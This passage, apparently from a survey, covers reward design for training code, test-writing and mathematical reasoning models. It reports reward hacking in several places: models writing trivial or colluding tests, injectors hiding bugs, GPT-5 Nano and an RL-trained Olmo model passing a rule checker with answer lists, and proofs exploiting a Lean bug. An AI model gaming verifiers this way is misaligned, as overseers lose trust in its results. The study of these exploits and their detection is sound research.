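| Test writer | Correct expected output | Correct and breaks the program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen 7B, fixed set of faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen 7B, with new faulty programs | 74.4% | 37.0% |

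For the last row, whenever the test writer could already break a program, GPT-4o-mini made new attempts at the same problem. The system looked for an attempt that passed the test writer's test but failed the problem's human-written tests, and trained the test writer on that program instead. GPT-4o-mini stayed unchanged throughout. Most of the gain came from the reward, with about three points from the harder programs. Asking GPT-4o-mini to write subtly flawed code on purpose worked less well than collecting its unintentional mistakes.

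Li and colleagues also varied the reward, using the fixed set of programs. In this table, an input is "revealing" if the faulty program gives a wrong result on it, whatever output the model predicted:

| What earns reward | Correct expected output | Revealing input | Correct and breaks the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs and revealing inputs, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only correct tests that break the program | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
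| All of these together | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

Rewarding the model separately for inputs that reveal bugs produced many more such inputs, but the model predicted the right output for only 48% of them, compared with 63% when it had to get both right. The share of usable tests hardly changed. None of these runs rewarded tests that failed because their expected output was wrong, so they don't show how quickly a model would learn to write such tests.

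Yunhao Liang and colleagues found the opposite shift when they rewarded correctness but not finding faults. The share of correct tests rose from 28.6% to 47.0%, but the model chose easier inputs. Even if all the expected outputs had been correct, those inputs would have exposed only 21.6% of a fixed set of wrong programs, down from 24.1% before training. In both studies, finding an input that exposes a fault and working out its correct output were separate skills. A crash oracle requires only the first, because the test writer doesn't have to predict what the program should return.

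### Code-A1

ATGen trains only the test writer. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also trains the code writer, setting the two against each other after starting both from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. The code writer produces eight programs for each of 9,688 programming questions. The test writer reads each program and writes suites of exactly five tests for it.

The system runs every test on a reference solution first. If the expected output is wrong, it substitutes the correct one and keeps the input, so the code writer never faces a false answer. The test writer's reward is

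R = α × V + (1 − α) × A

where V is the share of its tests that were valid as written, and A measures difficulty. If p is the share of the corrected tests that the program passes, A = 1 − p. Once the system has stored tests that earlier programs failed, A becomes (p_old − p + 1)/2, where p_old is the pass rate on those stored tests. New tests then earn more if they are harder than the old ones. The code writer's reward is its average pass rate on old and new tests.

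With α = 0.5, the value used in the main runs, and no stored tests, three possible suites would score as follows:

| Suite of five tests | V | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs, correct outputs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Easy inputs, wrong outputs | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Harder inputs, four correct outputs, program fails three | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Without the correction, the program would fail every test in the suite with wrong expected outputs, and that suite would earn 0.5, the same as the easy suite with correct ones.

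After 111 training steps, the code writers' average scores on three benchmarks were:

| Model size | Before training | Trained on fixed tests | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

The advantage over fixed tests is a point or less. The test writers improved more in relative terms. Their combined score, which multiplies the tests' accuracy by their ability to catch planted faults, rose from 3.6 to 7.1 for the smallest model and from 14.7 to 19.7 for the largest. Even so, only about 37% of the largest model's tests were correct.

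Dropping the validity term (α = 0) cut the smallest model's combined score to 3.9, barely above its starting point. Training became unstable, and the model found hard tests by chance rather than by learning to write them. The reference solution was still correcting the tests' answers, so wrong answers didn't cause the drop. With only the validity term (α = 1), the model wrote trivial tests that gave the code writer inflated rewards.

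In another run, the test writer supplied only inputs, and the reference solution provided the expected outputs. The code writer's average barely changed, at 56.6%, but the test writer's accuracy fell to 11.2%, below that of the untrained model. The code writer evidently benefits from well-chosen inputs, whether the expected outputs come from the test writer or the reference solution. Training the test writer to predict outputs matters if it will later have to work without a reference solution.

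### One model in both roles

Aozhe Wang and colleagues use two models because they expect a single one to collude with itself. If it can see the code it is testing, it may write trivial tests, since the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak testing. The formulas above show how this could happen. With α = 0.5 and no stored tests, the two roles together earn

p + 0.5V + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5V + 0.5p

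The combined reward of the test writer and code writer is highest when every test is valid and the program passes all of them. In the table of suites, their total is 1.5 with the easy correct tests and 1.1 with the harder ones. However, GRPO normally compares a test suite only with other test suites, and the harder suite still gets the higher reward in that comparison. The incentive to collude would be strong only if the trainer also credited the test writer with the code writer's reward.

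The experiments don't settle the matter, because the single-model version hid the code from the test writer to prevent collusion. At the smallest model size, that version averaged 55.9% on coding. Two separate models averaged 57.0% when the test writer could read the code and 55.0% when it couldn't. Separation alone therefore brought no visible benefit. The gain came from letting the test writer read the code, which the researchers considered safe only with two models.

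Using two models also doesn't prevent shared mistakes, especially when both start as copies of one model. If both wrongly treat sorting as removing duplicates, the code will drop them and the test will expect a list without them. A trusted answer from outside the models would expose the mistake. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to write both code and tests without reference solutions, but its main version still relies on trusted unit tests to label the programs, as the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes.

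### Planting bugs for a solver

In Self-Play SWE-RL, one model again plays both roles, but it breaks working software instead of writing tests for new code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model a real code repository with no bug reports and no instructions for running its tests. As the injector, the model works out how to run the tests, writes a patch that plants a bug, and writes a second patch that deletes or weakens tests so the bug is harder to notice. As the solver, it receives the damaged code and a reversed copy of the second patch, which shows the tests its fix must pass.

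Before the solver sees a bug, the system checks it by running the code. The main checks are:

- A minimum number of tests pass on the original code.
- A minimum number of those tests fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of the failing tests pass after the injector weakens them, so the second patch really does hide something.
- For each file the bug patch changed, restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass. This rules out changes that contribute nothing to the bug.

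The original code acts as the reference, much as the fixed build does in CyberGym's two-build check. A test with a wrong expected answer fails on the original code too, so it can't make a harmless change look like a bug.

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The system restores the original test files before judging a repair and deletes the project's history, so the solver can't gain by editing the tests or looking up the old code. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is −1 if the bug fails the checks, −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. With eight attempts, the injector earns 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once and 0.1 for one that it repairs four times. But if each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight fail about a third of the time, and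 the injector gets −0.8. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues calculate that the best target is a success rate of about 20%.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta this way. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written issues and tests. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with a different model and only 101 starting issues, and the SWE-Bench Pro score rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%. The gain may have been small partly because most planted bugs gave the solver no training signal. In a preliminary test with four attempts per bug, the attempts either all failed or all succeeded for 50 of 63 bugs, and GRPO's advantage is zero when every attempt gets the same reward.

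The solver is still rewarded for passing a test suite, and it can see the tests. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues warn that it could learn to fit those tests instead of repairing the bug, though they did not observe this. They also describe a theoretical way for an injector to earn a high reward without teaching the solver anything. It could plant a failure that occurs at random, at the rate that maximizes its reward, and scramble the code so that the solver can't find the cause.

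### Real failures that teach the wrong thing

In one documented case, a bug-planting reward failed even though the tests gave no false verdicts. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plant and repair bugs in short Python programs. A planted bug counted if the program ran and failed at least one test, and it earned the full reward if the model repaired it on some attempts but not others. The model got better at repairing realistic bugs at first and then got worse, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. It had come to plant difficult, peculiar bugs that programmers rarely make.

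Each of those bugs made a test fail, so the verifier was correct each time. But the designer also wanted the bugs to be realistic, and the reward didn't check for that. A reward for any crash similarly leaves out something the designer wants.

Choi and colleagues added a bonus for bugs that resemble a reference set of 900 realistic ones, and mixed those 900 into the solver's training. The average repair rate was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary self-play, with gains of 11 points on bugs written by language models and 3.4 on bugs written by people.

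### What the reference solution still has to supply

Pairing the two rewards does improve the test suite, because an adversarial test writer targets weaknesses in the current code. In one Code-A1 example, a program had to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. It passed the eight fixed tests and the test writer's early tests, including a list of four zeros. After training, the test writer tried [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, and the program listed the same triplet twice.

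The suite still tests only a sample of possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass it. ATGen's training depends on this, since it kept finding wrong programs that passed the latest test. The code writer can also benefit without training alongside the test writer. When Aozhe Wang and colleagues used the trained test writer's output as a fixed suite for a new 1.5B code writer, the code writer averaged 56.8%, almost as high as the 57.0% from training the two together.

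The test writer's reward is nearly as trustworthy as a crash only because a reference solution checks the tests' expected answers. Models that write tests without one often get those answers wrong, as shown by the repair tests in Rajan's audit that rejected the reference fix. In *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) also train the two roles against each other, and likewise count a failure only on tests that the reference solution passes. They reward validity separately, dividing the number of valid tests by a set minimum so that a suite with one trivial test can't earn the full validity reward.

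*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) makes explicit that a reference solution can confirm a test's expected output without showing that its input is allowed. Suppose a function must return the largest number in a non-empty list, and the reference happens to return 0 for an empty one. A test that expects 0 for an empty list would fail a correct program that stops with an error instead. The validity rules that ATGen and Code-A1 describe would accept this test because its expected output matches the reference's. The same fault occurs when a fuzz harness breaks a library's rules and the resulting crash is counted as a bug in the library.

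*CodeHacker* (2026) addresses this with a separate program that checks each input against the problem's stated limits. That program can be wrong too, so an agent first attacks it with forbidden inputs it should reject and unusual but legal ones it should accept. The audit of test generation instead runs every other accepted solution on the input and drops the test if any fails to finish or disagrees. This check would catch the empty list if one of those solutions stopped with an error, but it would miss a mistake that all the accepted solutions share.

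## Counterexamples, induced rules and formal proofs

A mathematical theorem is usually a universal claim, so a trainer can reward a model for finding counterexamples to false conjectures, much as they can use a crash oracle to reward it for finding inputs that crash a program. Unlike bug finding, mathematics also has thousands of proved statements, which certainly have no counterexample. Researchers can use these to see how a model trained to look for faults behaves when there are none.

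### Counterexamples

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built SymCE, a set of 4,707 conjectures in undergraduate algebra and real analysis. They made each one by removing a condition from a true theorem, which usually makes it false. For example, one theorem gives a degree-four polynomial as the simplest one with √a + √b as a root, provided that a, b and ab are not squares. The claim fails if a can be a square, because when a = 1 and b = 2, the root 1 + √2 is also a root of the simpler polynomial x² − 2x − 1.

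Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short checking program for each conjecture. The model being trained submits one line of Python describing a proposed counterexample. The program checks whether the proposal meets each of the remaining conditions, which define the set of permitted inputs D, and whether it breaks the conclusion. One researcher checked 177 of these verdicts by hand and disagreed with four.

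Zouak and colleagues first fine-tuned the model Qwen3-4B on 1,000 worked counterexamples, then trained it with GRPO on about 3,500 more conjectures. The model could also give up by answering NONE. They compared a reward that gave partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. Their formulas work out as follows:

| Answer | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
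| Breaks the conclusion but violates a remaining condition | At least 0.75 | 1 |
| Meets the remaining conditions but doesn't break the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |
| Python that doesn't run | About −1 | −1 |

They then tested the models on 201 new false conjectures and 347 true theorems. They presented the true theorems once with the training prompt, which asks for a counterexample, and once with a plain question about whether the theorem is true. The figures for trained models are averages over four runs:

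| Model | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognised, training prompt | True theorems recognised, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned on counterexamples | 34% | 0% | 16% |
| Then trained with partial credit | 49% | 33% | 71% |
| Then trained with all-or-nothing reward | 46% | 66% | 75% |

After fine-tuning on counterexamples alone, the model could no longer recognise a true theorem under the training prompt in any of the four runs. Every training example contained a counterexample, so the model produced one regardless of the question. Given a true theorem about limits of continuous functions, it offered the textbook sequence xⁿ as a counterexample, although xⁿ doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The same thing happened with a second model, Gemma-3-4B.

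Reinforcement learning reversed the collapse, but it may not have improved on the original model. The untrained model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and those answers count as failures in the table. Under a looser scoring rule, which takes the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the answer, the untrained model scores 86% with the training prompt, compared with 69% after all-or-nothing training.

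The two rewards led to similar success on false conjectures but very different behaviour on true theorems. Zouak and colleagues attribute this difference to partial credit. Under the partial-credit reward, a failed counterexample that meets some of the conditions earns more than NONE, so the model learns to always propose one. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a failed counterexample earns the same as NONE, but NONE has the advantage of always running. With the plain question, however, the all-or-nothing reward led by only four points on average and did worse in one of the four runs.

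So a reward for finding faults doesn't necessarily make a model see faults everywhere, even if its training data contain almost no sound cases. But neither reward gave the model credit for recognising a true theorem. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it seems to have learned to give up when unsure instead. In one run, it answered NONE on 10% of the false conjectures, compared with 2% under partial credit. The conjectures it gave up on included the one about √a + √b, for which the model trained with partial credit found a = 1 and b = 2.

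A trainer could add proved theorems and reward the answer NONE on those. The equivalent for bug finding would be large programs known to be free of bugs, which would be much harder to get.

The all-or-nothing reward also accepts invalid counterexamples, because the published formula checks only whether the conclusion fails. For example, a = 1 and b = 4 would earn full reward even though b is a square, which the conjecture forbids. After training in the same run, 59% of the model's answers made the conclusion false, but only 50% also met the remaining conditions. About one in six of the answers that would earn the reward were therefore false positives, much like crashes caused by forbidden inputs.

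In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 575,000 candidate problems in the same way, but they required a formal proof that a counterexample exists. They also gave partial credit for proving that some case violates the removed condition, which any real counterexample must do because the original theorem would otherwise apply. The model proposes a counterexample but has to prove only that one exists, so a wrong proposal can still earn the reward if the proof relies on a different case.

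### Rules that list the examples

In rule induction, a model sees a few labelled examples and must find the general rule behind them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with logic puzzles about trains. The model reads which cars each train pulls and whether the train goes east or west, then writes a short rule that explains the directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east.

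The usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the predicted directions with the real ones. The answer "train0 goes east" also passes this check, although it predicts nothing about any other train. It is like a program that looks up the expected answers to its tests. Some models submitted plain lists of such answers. Others disguised the list as a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified by number.

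Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the objects and running the same answer again:

1. The checker replaces every train and car name, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car, car0, becomes c1. Colours and other properties stay the same.
2. It applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle.
3. A rule about red cars still gives the right directions. A list fails because train0 no longer exists.

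The table gives results for some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. A shortcut is an answer that passes the usual check but fails after renaming.

| Model | Passes both checks | Shortcuts | Score under the usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
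| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The usual check would rank GPT-5 Nano first, although it found almost no real rules. Shortcuts were also far more common on hard puzzles than on easy ones, presumably because harder puzzles make the rule harder to find but don't make a list harder to write.

None of the models believed to have been trained without RLVR took shortcuts. However, what is believed about OpenAI's training methods is partly guesswork, and two Olmo models trained with RLVR didn't take shortcuts either. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual check as the reward and the other with the renaming check. The first copy began to exploit its checker after about 250 steps. By the end, its reward was about 3.5 points higher, on a scale of 10, than the renaming check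 would have given it. The second copy showed almost no such gap. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle.

Renaming removes only the shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still list each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, and this longer rule would still pass after renaming. To catch it, a checker would have to limit the length of the rule or test it on new trains.

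### Formal proofs

A proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases without testing any of them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks them.

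Suppose φ is a universal statement written in Lean, and a model submits a text π as its proof. If the kernel accepts π, the designer learns that

∃π: π is a valid proof of φ.

The proof checker thus turns a universal claim into the claim that a proof exists, which one accepted proof establishes. Like a crash oracle, the checker gives reward when its result is strong evidence. A rejected proof is weak evidence against φ, since another proof may work.

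With a formal proof, untested inputs, the main weakness of a test suite, are no longer a problem. But the kernel can't check whether φ means what the designer intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems, covering 13 released versions and about 10,000 problems. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of these a machine could prove that something was wrong.

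These totals can't be read as an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and most findings are only warnings, such as a division with no condition ruling out a zero divisor. Half of the 398 proven faults come from the ProverBench benchmark, which declared 199 statements as axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

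Some faults make a statement too easy to prove. The statement "every x that meets condition H has property C" is vacuously true if nothing meets H. In an early version of one CombiBench problem, the conditions contradicted each other, so a trivial proof was enough. Other translations omit part of the problem, such as by asking for a proof of an inequality but not for the cases where the two sides are equal. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a collection of Paul Erdős's problems because the Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

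Other faults make a true statement impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This makes (a − b) + b = a false when a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty problems that nobody could have proved as written. Of two provers that had solved none of them, one then solved three and the other solved two. But correcting statements that were too weak in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the scores of the provers tested.

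If a trainer used these problems for reinforcement learning, an impossible statement would give every attempt a reward of zero, which would waste computing time and teach the model nothing. A vacuous statement would reward the model for noticing the contradiction in its assumptions. Looking for contradictions works on every vacuous statement, so a model could learn to do it habitually if such statements were common. The audit measured benchmark scores and didn't test this.

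Models can also exploit the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, the "apply?" command could appear to succeed without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checking which axioms each proof uses and using the strictest available checks for training rewards.

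A wrong statement is more likely when a model translates the problem as well as proving it, just as false crashes became more common when models wrote their own fuzz harnesses. Gupta and Joshi cite one training method that translates proposed answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Human review helps but misses some errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 textbook statements, and a majority of the human reviewers accepted at least three that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

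Readers can make a similar mistake when a paper comes with Lean code. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with such code. The code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a Xena blog post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

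### A counterexample and a proof from 2026

Two famous problems that AI helped to solve in 2026 show how much the evidence for the two kinds of claim can differ. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map must have an inverse, so that no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

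In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao, a mathematician, gives it in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy = −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

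The map must also meet the conjecture's condition that its determinant is constant at every point. Multiplying out the algebra proves this universal claim for all points at once, because more than a thousand possible terms cancel, leaving −2. Tao calls the verification extremely quick, but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample with another proof checker, Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

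If the Riemann hypothesis is true, by contrast, no single example could settle it. It is the conjecture that, apart from a well-understood set, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They used four criteria from a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which warns readers to run such tests before trusting Lean code written by an AI:

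1. **The formal statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody had written it to suit the proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
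4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The fourth criterion matters because Lean's kernel has had a bug that undermined its guarantee. The checkers also read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the result wasn't itself declared as an axiom. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

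The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines, while nobody could read the Riemann proof in full. In both cases, people only had to judge a short statement and could leave the rest to calculation. Neither check requires an explanation of why the result is true. Tao spends most of the note working out where the Jacobian map comes from, and the Lean community looks to mathematicians to explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof.
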